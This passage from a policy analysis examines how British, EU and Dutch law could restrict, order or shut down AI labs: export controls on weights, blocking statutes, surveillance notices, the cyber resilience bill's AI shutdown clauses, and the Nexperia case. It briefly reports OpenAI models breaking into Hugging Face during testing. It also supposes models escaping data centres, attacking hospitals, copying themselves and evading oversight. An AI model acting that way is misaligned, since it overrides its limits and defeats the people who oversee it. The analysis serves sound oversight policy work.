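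Other member states could then follow, since one member state may require licences for items on another's list (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The July 2026 compilation contains Dutch, Spanish and Finnish lists. Finland's comes closest to covering AI, since it includes the specialised chips used to train and run models, along with related computers and technology.

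An export that needs a licence can still go ahead if the government grants one. EU countries reported 487 refusals in 2024, against more than 133,000 authorisations and notifications, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) on that year's exports. But a government that wanted to keep a particular model in the country could refuse the licence.

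A French entry for weights would still differ from the American order in three ways. First, Lab P could keep training and serving customers in the EU. Second, the Regulation has no general equivalent of the American rule that treats showing technology to a foreigner at home as an export, so Lab P's Chinese or American researchers in Paris could keep working. Third, Lab P might still be able to answer prompts from New York. A court could decide that "making available in an electronic form" covers this, or that it doesn't, because Lab P would make only the model's answers available and the software would stay in Paris. If the court agreed with France, Lab P could block users by location, which is much easier than sorting them by nationality.

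The lists exempt software and technology already in the public domain, so France could not use export controls to restrict models whose weights Mistral has published. It might be able to require a licence before weights are first published, but that is less certain. In 2012 the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published research on how bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. He got the licence but challenged the requirement. A court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the government could require a licence.

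### What British ministers could add, and how fast

The Export Control Act 2002, Britain's main law on the subject, lets ministers make orders controlling the transfer of technology out of the country by any means, including email and conversation. An order must normally serve a purpose that the Act recognises, such as protecting national security or preventing terrorism or serious crime, but one that expires within a year can serve other purposes.

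Parliament can annul such an order but need not approve it first. By convention, ministers leave 21 days before it takes effect, but they can skip this wait in an emergency. In March 2024 they used this procedure to add quantum computers and some advanced chip technology to the British export control list from 1 April, and they could add model weights just as quickly.

British ministers can also send notices about unlisted items. Since 2022 these have covered items for military, police or security forces in China, and the EU rules don't clearly allow notices for that purpose. But like the EU rules, the British notices depend on who will use the item, so ministers could not use one to stop exports to every country.

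An order against exporting weights would have little effect on Lab L's parent, which already has a copy in California and trains its large models in America. But Lab L also sends California code, experimental results and ideas for training, and ministers could try to add these to the list of controlled exports. Unlike the power to review asset purchases, export control would let ministers act even if the parent already owned everything Lab L produced. The Act protects ordinary scientific communication and the publication of information, however, and ministers may interfere with these only as far as necessary. Banning Lab L's researchers from talking to their colleagues in California would also destroy most of the lab's value to its owner, which might then close it.

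### When London and Washington give opposite orders

Suppose British hospitals use Lab L's model to read scans, and Washington sends the parent a letter like the one Anthropic received. The British government orders Lab L to keep the hospitals' service running. (Whether it has the power to do so is a separate question.)

The American order would still apply to a copy of the model in London. American export law covers American technology even after it has gone abroad, and Lutnick's letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country. Lab L is itself a foreign company, so its parent could no longer lawfully let it use new versions. The parent's executives would risk up to 20 years in prison for wilfully breaking export law, so they might well have the London copy disabled from California.

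In such a conflict, a British minister can use the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid a business in Britain to comply with foreign trade controls that damage British trading interests. The ban can cover only what the business does outside the foreign country's territory. Under such a ban, Lab L's directors in London could face an unlimited fine for cutting off the hospitals, but the parent company's staff in California would not be fined for doing so.

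In 1982 President Reagan banned foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American technology, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. British ministers used the Act to forbid four companies, including John Brown Engineering, from complying. The French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors, and a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company to honour its contract. The American government responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology. Reagan lifted the ban in November after months of protest from America's allies.

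The European governments got their deliveries because the equipment was in Europe and worked without further help from America. Lab L's position is weaker. It has a copy of the weights in Britain and staff who could run it, but only a few computers, and the hospitals' service may depend on American cloud software. If the British government acted before the parent company disabled the British copy, it might keep the most urgent hospital services running for a while, but it could not obtain the next model or make the parent company repair this one.

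Even a warning from Washington can be enough to make an American company threaten to cut off a customer in Europe. When the United States sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, Microsoft reportedly told the court to disconnect his email or lose Microsoft's service altogether, according to Chavez.

### The blocking statute and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

If Lab L were in Dublin instead, the EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, would not cover American export control law as it stands. The statute forbids companies incorporated in the EU to comply with certain foreign laws and lets them sue for losses that those laws cause. It applies only to the laws listed in its annex, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission can add to the annex, subject to objections from the Parliament and the member states. Adding sanctions on Iran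 in 2018 took two months.

Once the annex included the American law, Lab L's Irish company could not legally obey Washington without the Commission's permission, which can be granted if disobeying would seriously harm the company or the EU. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a customer can rely on the statute in court. If there is evidence that a supplier ended a contract to comply with a listed law, the supplier has to prove it had another reason. An Irish hospital could use this ruling against the Irish company, but the statute does not bind the American parent. The statute also has a poor record. Total and other large European companies left Iran in 2018 despite the update, because they had more to lose in America.

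The Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation 2023/2675, lets the EU respond when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state to change a policy. The EU can impose tariffs, limits on services and investment, or export restrictions, which could in principle cover ASML's machines. The June order would probably not qualify, because Washington was worried about a flaw in a model and demanded nothing from Europe. If Washington cut Europeans off to make the Commission drop a fine on Google, the EU would have a strong case for using the instrument.

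Even then, the Instrument would not require any lab to serve anyone. It gives the EU a slow way to put pressure on Washington. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the governments then have about eight weeks to decide, by qualified majority, whether coercion has occurred. If they decide it has, the EU must try to negotiate before it can retaliate.

The Commission has also proposed reducing the dependence. Its draft Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 would require public bodies to use cloud services with stronger protection from foreign control for sensitive work. At the second of four levels, a provider would have to show that it had taken measures against being forced to apply foreign sanctions. ICLE, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, objects in *Europe's Sovereignty Stack* that no such certificate would have preserved access to Anthropic's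 models in June. That is correct, because no European company had a copy of the weights. The objection is less persuasive for a hospital that can use a somewhat weaker model, because Lab P could supply one from Paris without asking an American parent. Lab P would still need American chips when it next expanded its data centre.

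## Orders from British ministers: the Apple notice and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Suppose AISI tests Lab L's next model in London and finds that the model can take over a hospital's network. AISI can warn the lab and tell ministers, but no British statute on AI lets anyone stop the lab from releasing the model. The lab could also have refused the test. Ministers have an older power to give secret orders to companies that handle communications, and they reportedly used it against Apple in 2025. In 2026 Parliament also debated a cyber security bill that would let ministers give more orders, some of which could affect labs.

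### Testing by consent

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) and had tested over 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This testing depends on the labs' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's access to models before release is under threat (2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

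Even when a lab cooperates with testing, it decides what to do about the results. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange in the House of Lords about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. A questioner said AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before launch, including one that might extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The exchange doesn't establish how serious the flaws were or whether Anthropic fixed any before the release. But if AISI and Anthropic had disagreed about the launch, Anthropic would have made the final decision.

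For years ministers defended this arrangement. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, and a junior technology minister replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). So the medicines regulator examines a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator examines a bank's use of a chatbot, but neither supervises the lab that trained the underlying model. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and noted that no single body coordinates it.

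The break-in at Hugging Face put more pressure on the government. On 4 September, the chair of the science committee wrote to Narayan to ask whether the labs' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The fullest criticism came on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models, weak controls on what labs do with a model internally before release, and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment.

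These three gaps matter at different stages of a model's development and use. An access power would let AISI test Lab L's model without the lab's permission. Controls on internal use would matter while the lab was still training the model or using it for its own research, when the EU's AI Act is also weak. A power to halt deployment would matter once the lab had decided to sell the model. The committee adds "irreversible release", chiefly the publication of weights, as a separate gap.

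The committee also wants a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. But it concedes that companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, in the United States and China, develop most of the leading models.

### The order to Apple

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups in its iCloud storage service. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple could not read these backups, because customers who had switched on Advanced Data Protection held the only keys.

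The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the main British law on surveillance. Such a notice makes a company build or keep the ability to help the authorities. It can require the company to remove encryption the company itself has applied. Even with a notice in place, the police or an intelligence service still need a warrant or another authorisation to read a particular person's data.

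A Secretary of State issues the notice. The minister must first consult the company, consider the likely benefits, cost, technical feasibility and number of users affected, and conclude that the notice is necessary and proportionate. The notice cannot take effect until a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, has reviewed and approved that conclusion. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the body of commissioners, to decide instead.

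The company may not reveal that the notice exists without the minister's permission. It normally has 28 days to send the notice back for review, and the minister must then consult a judicial commissioner and a technical board with members from industry and the intelligence services. During the review, the company need not carry out the disputed requirements, but under amendments passed in 2024 it may not make changes to its service that would reduce its ability to help the authorities. A company that suspected a notice was coming would therefore be better off strengthening its encryption before the notice arrived.

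Apple did not build the access. On 21 February it stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain, so Apple could read their backups and be made to hand them over under an ordinary warrant. It also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance, often in private. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April the tribunal refused because it did not accept that publishing the bare facts would damage national security.

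By August 2025, pressure from Washington had achieved more than the litigation. That month Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to press reports in October, the Home Office served a new notice in September that covered only British users. The government has not confirmed either notice.

### Is a chatbot company a telecommunications operator?

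Ministers can serve these notices on a "telecommunications operator", a term that covers far more than phone companies. Under the Act, it includes anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, even from abroad, and anyone who controls a telecommunication system that is partly in the UK. A service counts if it helps people create, manage or store communications that such a system may carry. A "communication" can be data of any description, and the definition expressly includes signals between a person and a thing.

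A chatbot fits these words quite well. The user and a machine exchange text over the internet, and the company usually stores the conversation. Many chatbots also draft and send emails. A lab might object that it takes part in the conversation rather than carrying it, just as a shop that takes orders online isn't a phone company. Official guidance partly supports this argument, because it treats websites and apps as operators only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service. No British court appears to have ruled publicly on whether chatbots qualify, and a lab that received a notice could not lawfully tell the public about it.

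Lab L almost certainly meets at least part of the definition, because it controls a computer network in London and the words "controls a telecommunication system", read literally, include a private network. It is less clear what a minister could make the lab do.

A technical capability notice could require Lab L to keep its customers' conversations accessible under a warrant. If the lab planned to encrypt the conversations so that its own staff could not read them, it would face the same choice as Apple. But because the notice exists to support surveillance, a minister could not use it to postpone a launch or order Lab L to make its model refuse certain requests.

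The Act also provides for a much more broadly worded "national security notice". With a judicial commissioner's approval, again, a minister can use it to require an operator in the UK to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary in the interests of national security. Read literally, this could include switching off a model. But the Act's examples suggest a narrower purpose, since they concern help for the intelligence services and services needed in an emergency. Courts tend to interpret general words in a statute by their context, and they would look for clearer language before accepting that Parliament had let ministers close part of a business in secret. In an emergency a minister might well try it anyway, and Lab L would have to argue its case in a closed tribunal.

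With a warrant for "equipment interference", the intelligence services can also hack into computers to obtain communications or "any other information", which includes model weights. A minister signs the warrant and a judicial commissioner approves it. If MI5 had good reason to think that Lab L's model threatened national security, it could in principle obtain a copy without the lab's knowledge and let experts study it. The Act limits copying and retention to authorised purposes, so the government couldn't use the warrant to run the model for its own convenience.

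### Data centres and critical suppliers

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would expand the 2018 regulations on the computer systems behind essential services. Those regulations already require operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents. The Bill would tighten the reporting duty to require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72.

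The Bill also extends the rules to large data centres, with Ofcom as their regulator. The original text covers data centres with at least one megawatt of capacity, or ten megawatts if a company runs the centre only for its own business. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that cyber risk was a major reason for including data centres, according to Westminster Brief. Lab L's few British computers would be well below ten megawatts. If the lab rented space in a big commercial data centre, the building's operator would have the duties.

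A lab could come under the Bill more directly as a "critical supplier". A regulator can give a company this status if the company directly supplies an essential service, depends on computer systems to do so, and could cause serious disruption to the economy or daily life if those systems failed. Supplying a single customer may be enough. Lord Ravensdale proposed an amendment, listed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), that would rule this out and reserve the status for suppliers whose failure could spread across several sectors.

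Many members of both Houses thought the Bill had overlooked AI. In the Lords debate on 14 July, speakers complained of an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones then proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services, which already includes search engines. They called this a probing amendment, which members use to make a minister explain a clause. Other proposals would have let AISI decide when a small digital company posed a disproportionate risk, or required digital companies to follow its guidance.

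### Directions to protect national security

Clause 43 of the Bill lets a minister give a binding direction to a regulated company when its computer systems pose a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. The government then tabled amendments, printed in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, that would let ministers extend clause 43 by regulation to other companies that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services. If hospitals came to depend on Lab L's model, ministers might add Lab L.

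The same amendments create "vendor-related directions", which the minister gives to the vendor's customer. Suppose the company that balances Britain's electricity grid uses a model that Lab L's parent runs in California, and the minister thinks the model could damage the grid. The minister could order the grid company to disable the model, restrict its use or stop installing it. This applies wherever the vendor is established and wherever it provides the service from.

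This would give ministers power over a lab that has customers in Britain but no other presence there. It resembles the 2022 orders that required British telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. But it applies only to the organisations that ministers specify in regulations. Members of the public could keep using the lab's chatbot, and the lab could keep training and selling its models everywhere else.

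The minister must first consult the customer and the vendor, as far as practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. The minister can order them to keep the matter secret. The government would publish a notice of each vendor-related direction, with exceptions for commercial harm and national security, and report the number to Parliament every year.

Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations that specify who can receive these orders. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations at once, but they would lapse unless both Houses approved them within 28 days, not counting long breaks in Parliament's sittings. Anything ministers had already done under the regulations would remain valid even if they lapsed. In theory, a minister could therefore bring a new kind of company under the law and give it an order on the same day.

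As introduced, the Bill allowed penalties of up to £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for disobeying a direction. A company could ask the High Court for judicial review. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an appeal to the Upper Tribunal against penalties and formal findings of a breach. The tribunal would decide such cases afresh, and the company would not have to pay in the meantime. He took the idea from the Lords' Constitution Committee.

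### Alex Sobel's shutdown clause

None of these directions was designed for an AI system that has got out of control. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power for that situation. Under *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026), regulations could let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment, including George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister.

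The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something has compromised the security or operation of one or more important computer systems;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it acted autonomously;
- the compromise poses a catastrophic risk, which means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

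The clause counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. This definition would leave out many of the cases that worry AI researchers most.

| Situation | Could ministers order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot in a British data centre helps attackers black out several cities | Yes |
| The same attack uses a chatbot that runs only in California | No, because there is no British data centre to shut down |
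| A public chatbot could attack hospitals but has not harmed any system | No |
| An unreleased model escapes from a British data centre and attacks hospitals | Probably not, because the lab has not made it available |

The last row matters because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, the month after MPs debated the Bill. A better clause would cover models during training and internal use, and let ministers act when an attack is imminent.

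The practical parts of Sobel's clause are more convincing. Data centres that train or run AI would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises. They could restart only after they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaking these rules would be a crime, and officials who reasonably believed one was happening or about to happen could close the premises or turn off systems themselves.

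The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House. If officials used their powers to close premises or turn off systems, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements, or to award compensation. The clause does not provide this remedy against the minister's original order, so the operator would have to challenge that order through ordinary judicial review.

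MPs considered new clauses to the Bill on 16 June, as recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Bill went to the Lords without Sobel's clause. Even if MPs had accepted it, ministers could not have shut anything down immediately, because the clause only allowed them to make regulations that would create the power to do so.

### The Lords try again

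Peers again called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who speaks often on technology, proposed such a kill switch and a new clause on "standards, inspection and enforcement powers" for AISI. The clause would have made AISI, which tests models by invitation, much more like a regulator.

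The government refused in September but did not rule out legislating later. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, Narayan (2026) promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

There is a reasonable case against giving AISI enforcement powers, apart from the cost to business. Labs show AISI unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If it could, their lawyers would control every conversation, as they do with most regulators. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the power to compel tests to another body, such as Ofcom, and letting AISI do the technical work. But labs would still be more guarded than they are today if they knew the results might lead to an order.

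On 12 October the government changed its approach. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore using the Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI "loss of control", where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could report near misses, and prepare for major incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision.

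### The clause of 26 October

A week later the government tabled a new clause on AI, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and stop them from recurring. The government would consult industry and set out the details in regulations.

Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article published two days before the Lords vote, that the clause would reach much further. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and sanction them if they refused. She thinks a developer could come under the Bill as a critical supplier whenever a British energy company or data centre used its model, even if the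 model's weights were published. She also objects that the government introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments.

The government presented the change as protection for essential services, and said it would work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". On that view, the duties would fall mainly on hospitals, power companies and data centres, and the main effect on a lab in California would be more questions from its British customers.

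The Bill's wording on critical suppliers supports Smith in one common situation. If a power company pays a lab to run a model for it over the internet, the lab supplies the power company directly and relies on its own computers to do so. A regulator could then designate the lab as a critical supplier, whatever the lab's nationality, if a failure of those computers might cause serious disruption in Britain.

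Her example of published weights is weaker. If the power company downloads one of Mistral's models and runs it on its own machines, Mistral may not know that the company is using it, and an outage at Mistral's data centre would not affect the grid. Mistral would therefore probably not meet the conditions for designation. The case is also less clear when a power company uses a lab's model through Microsoft's cloud, because its direct supplier is then Microsoft.

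The government's narrower description therefore fits today's uses of AI better, because few essential services would stop if a chatbot went offline. But it may not fit for long. As power companies and hospitals hand more work to AI agents, more labs will meet the test for critical suppliers without any change in the law. Much also depends on the regulations, which could cover any companies the final statute allows. Parliament has in effect put off the main question until it votes on those regulations, which it can accept or reject but not normally amend.

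Enforcement abroad would remain difficult. If Lab L's parent refused to let inspectors into its data centre in California, British officials could only try to fine it, or use a vendor-related direction to make essential services in Britain stop using its models.

When the Lords agreed to the clause, the Bill still needed a third reading in the Lords, the Commons' agreement to the Lords' changes, and royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an Act. It appears not to have received royal assent by early December 2026. Even after it does, ministers will need to make regulations before they can use the AI clause against a lab.

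### Should ministers be able to shut a model down?

The best argument for a shutdown power is that an incident may leave no time to create one. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Without a dedicated power, ministers would have to apply a surveillance law beyond its intended purpose, use the Civil Contingencies Act (Britain's general emergency law), or rush a bill through Parliament during the incident.

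A law written in advance can also be fairer to the lab, because Parliament can define the emergency, limit how long an order lasts and provide for compensation before a crisis. Engineers can work out how to turn off an AI system without turning off the hospital records stored in the same building. That preparation may prove more valuable than the legal power. Many companies would probably obey a minister's urgent request if their own systems were attacking hospitals, but they could not do so quickly without a plan.

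Opponents of a kill switch can reply that most of the strongest models run on American computers, so a British order would stop only the British copies. An agent that had already copied itself elsewhere would keep running. Shutting down a model might also take it away from people using it for defence, as happened when the American order of June 2026 cut off cyber defenders in allied countries. Kelly's article raises a related objection, that a kill switch leaves British companies as dependent on foreign technology as before.

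The power is also politically dangerous, because a minister who can switch off a data centre on "reasonable grounds" might act on bad intelligence or silence a service that embarrasses the government. Sobel's high threshold and the report to Parliament reduce this risk, but a report seven days later wouldn't restore any customers the company had lost.

Ministers have relied most on the argument about access to foreign models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory independent testing and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone. Smith makes a similar point, citing the figures on delayed releases in Britain, although the study behind them attributed most such delays to data protection law.

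This argument is much stronger against compulsory testing than against an emergency power. Testing before every release takes time and may expose a lab's secrets, so a lab could decide to launch in Britain last. A power that ministers could use only in a catastrophe would have almost no effect on a lab in an ordinary year. Few labs would give up a market of nearly 70 million people because its government might one day shut down a model that was attacking the power supply. A narrow shutdown power, covering unreleased models as well as public ones and subject to quick review by a judge, seems worth having even though it would address only part of the problem.

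### An international compact before a British AI law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by the end of November 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the government wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain has a dedicated AI bill.

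Seeking international agreement before legislating at home makes sense. If the United States and other countries accepted the same checks, labs would have less reason to avoid Britain, and officials in California could inspect what British officials cannot reach. The business committee also wants a global convention on AI safety in 2027, but it wants Britain to work on domestic legislation at the same time.

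The talks may take years or produce only general promises. Even a successful compact would not by itself let a minister give an order to Lab L, because in British law an international agreement does not create powers over companies until Parliament passes a statute to put it into effect. The government would therefore have to return to the questions about access, testing and shutdown that it declined to settle in the Bill.

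## The Dutch order to Nexperia in 2025

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, gave himself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. He used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had applied before. He needed neither a vote in parliament nor a declared emergency. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Karremans suspended the order after 50 days.

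Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It carries out the first stage of production, the "front end", largely in Hamburg and Greater Manchester. Most of the chips then go to China for the "back end", where workers cut them apart and package them. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019, so the purchase came too early for the minister to review it under the Dutch investment screening law.

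### What the Goods Availability Act allows

The Dutch parliament passed the Act early in the Cold War to make sure that essential goods would be available in a war. Under the original text, the Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), any minister could order the holder of a good to:

- leave it as it is, where it is and in its present use, unless the minister gives written permission for a change;
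- alter it, or the way it is used, as the order describes;
- stop consuming or processing it without permission;
- maintain it properly.

Ministers can now also demand that a good be handed over temporarily for inspection. Under the 1952 text, an order can require action outside the Netherlands and binds anyone who later acquires the good. The state must compensate holders for their losses. Inspectors can enter any workplace, with police help if necessary. If a company disobeys, the minister can have the work done at the company's expense and with its equipment, and its staff must help. Deliberate disobedience carried up to two years in prison. Parliament has amended the Act several times since 1952, but its basic design remains the same.

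The condition for using the Act has become looser. In 1952 the minister could use it only to secure goods for a war, a threat of war or related circumstances. The *Invoeringswet Coördinatiewet uitzonderingstoestanden* (Staatsblad, 1996), a reform of Dutch emergency law, changed this to "extraordinary circumstances", and the current text refers to preparation for emergencies. Because the Act is about preparation, a minister can use it in peacetime.

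Dutch law treats requisition much more strictly. Under the 1996 reform, the government must first activate the power by royal decree, on the prime minister's proposal, and immediately send parliament a bill on whether the power should stay in force. If parliament rejects the bill, the power lapses. NIPV's *Bevoegdhedenschema 9 schaarste algemeen*, an official table of powers for dealing with shortages, confirms that requisition still needs a royal decree. An order under the Goods Availability Act needs only the agreement of the minister of economic affairs, who was Karremans.

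Members of parliament asked the minister which emergency he had been preparing for. In his reply, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), he argued that a serious threat to economic security can count as an emergency, and that the emergency need only be imaginable. He pointed to Europe's dependence on Nexperia's chips and to the damage broken supply chains did during the Covid pandemic. This threshold is very low, because a minister can imagine an emergency for almost any product that many companies rely on. In practice, the power is therefore limited by necessity, proportionality and the cost of compensation.

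### What the minister ordered

The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs had been in voluntary talks with Nexperia about security since late 2023. According to its letter to parliament of 14 October, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), the minister then received serious indications that the chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. In a later letter, the ministry claimed that without intervention Nexperia's front-end production would soon have left Europe.

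According to the Dutch government's timeline, the minister decided in principle on 25 September and issued the order on 30 September, after contacting the prime minister and several colleagues. He belonged to a caretaker cabinet, and an election was a month away. He did not tell parliament about the order until 12 October, when others made it public.

For up to one year, the order let the minister block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025) says the company needed his approval to relocate parts of the business, dismiss executives or make other significant decisions. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes the order more broadly, as a ban on any change to assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. Normal production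 could continue under the order.

It is doubtful whether the Act goes this far. It lists orders about goods, their location and their use, but none about dismissing an executive. The minister answered this by treating factories, research facilities, know-how and intellectual property together as the company's "means of production", which he had to keep available. A court could accept that losing key managers puts those means at risk, or find that he had used a law about stockpiles to intervene in corporate governance. No Dutch court appears to have decided the point. Nexperia or its owner could object to the ministry and then go to court, but as Baker McKenzie notes, a legal challenge does not suspend the order.

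The state did not nationalise Nexperia. It acquired no shares and had no claim on the profits. The ministry did not put its own people in charge either, unlike Germany, which has done so at Russian-owned energy companies under trusteeship. The minister could use the veto to stop management from doing something harmful, but not to make it build a factory or find a new customer.

### The court that suspended the chief executive

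The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal imposed the most drastic measures. This court hears disputes about how companies are run, and it can change who controls a company while it investigates. Some of Nexperia's directors asked it to act, and on 1 October, the day after the minister's order, it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. A week later it upheld the suspension, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator's management.

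The court found well-founded reasons to doubt that Nexperia was being properly run. Its grounds included conflicts of interest and the company's failure to keep commitments on governance, including some made to the Dutch government. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) states that the government neither decided on these measures nor is responsible for them.

The two interventions had different legal tests and different applicants, but in practice they complemented each other. The minister could block harmful decisions but could not remove the man he suspected of making them. The court could remove him and transfer the votes attached to the shares. Its measures also lasted far longer than the minister's order. Courthouse News reports that the court ordered a formal investigation in early 2026, after a hearing at which Nexperia's lawyers accused Wingtech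 of a "scorched earth" policy and Wingtech called the Dutch intervention "incomprehensible".

### China's export ban and the carmakers

The minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had designed the order not to affect Nexperia's normal production and exports. But on 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites, which cut the company off from most of its finished chips. Late that month Nexperia stopped sending its Dongguan plant wafers, the silicon discs that hold the unfinished chips, because the local managers no longer followed instructions from the head office in Nijmegen.

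Carmakers had only small stocks and could not quickly approve replacement parts. Honda halted a plant in Mexico on 28 October, and other manufacturers warned of stoppages. China began to allow some exports in November, after its leaders met President Trump. On 19 November the Dutch minister suspended the order. The Dutch government, in another *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), presents the suspension as a constructive response to Chinese goodwill. Nexperia must still tell the minister about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites. *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* (Saha, 2025) reports that the company still needed its Chinese units to cooperate before it could restore the full supply chain.

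The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in December 2024. On the day of the Dutch order, it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would include Nexperia. The Dutch minister told parliament that he had acted without instructions from any country. Even if that is true, China had reason to see the Dutch order and the American extension as connected.

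Whether the intervention was worth the damage depends on how close Nexperia's European production was to leaving. The minister refused to publish the advice he received because it was classified, so outsiders can't check his claim. In a Tweede Kamer debate in December, Laurens Dassen of the Volt party accepted that the minister had needed to intervene but compared him to a driver who accelerates without updating the navigation. That criticism seems fair, because the ministry knew that Nexperia packaged most of its chips in China and had no substitute ready.

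### Two halves of one company

By late 2026 Nexperia's Chinese operations were in effect a separate business, and the two sides were fighting in Dutch and Chinese courts. The Chinese state media article *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $330 million), along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries.

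In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units in Amsterdam. It seeks $2 billion, roughly its 2022 revenue, and alleges that the defendants built a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court also granted an injunction to protect Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

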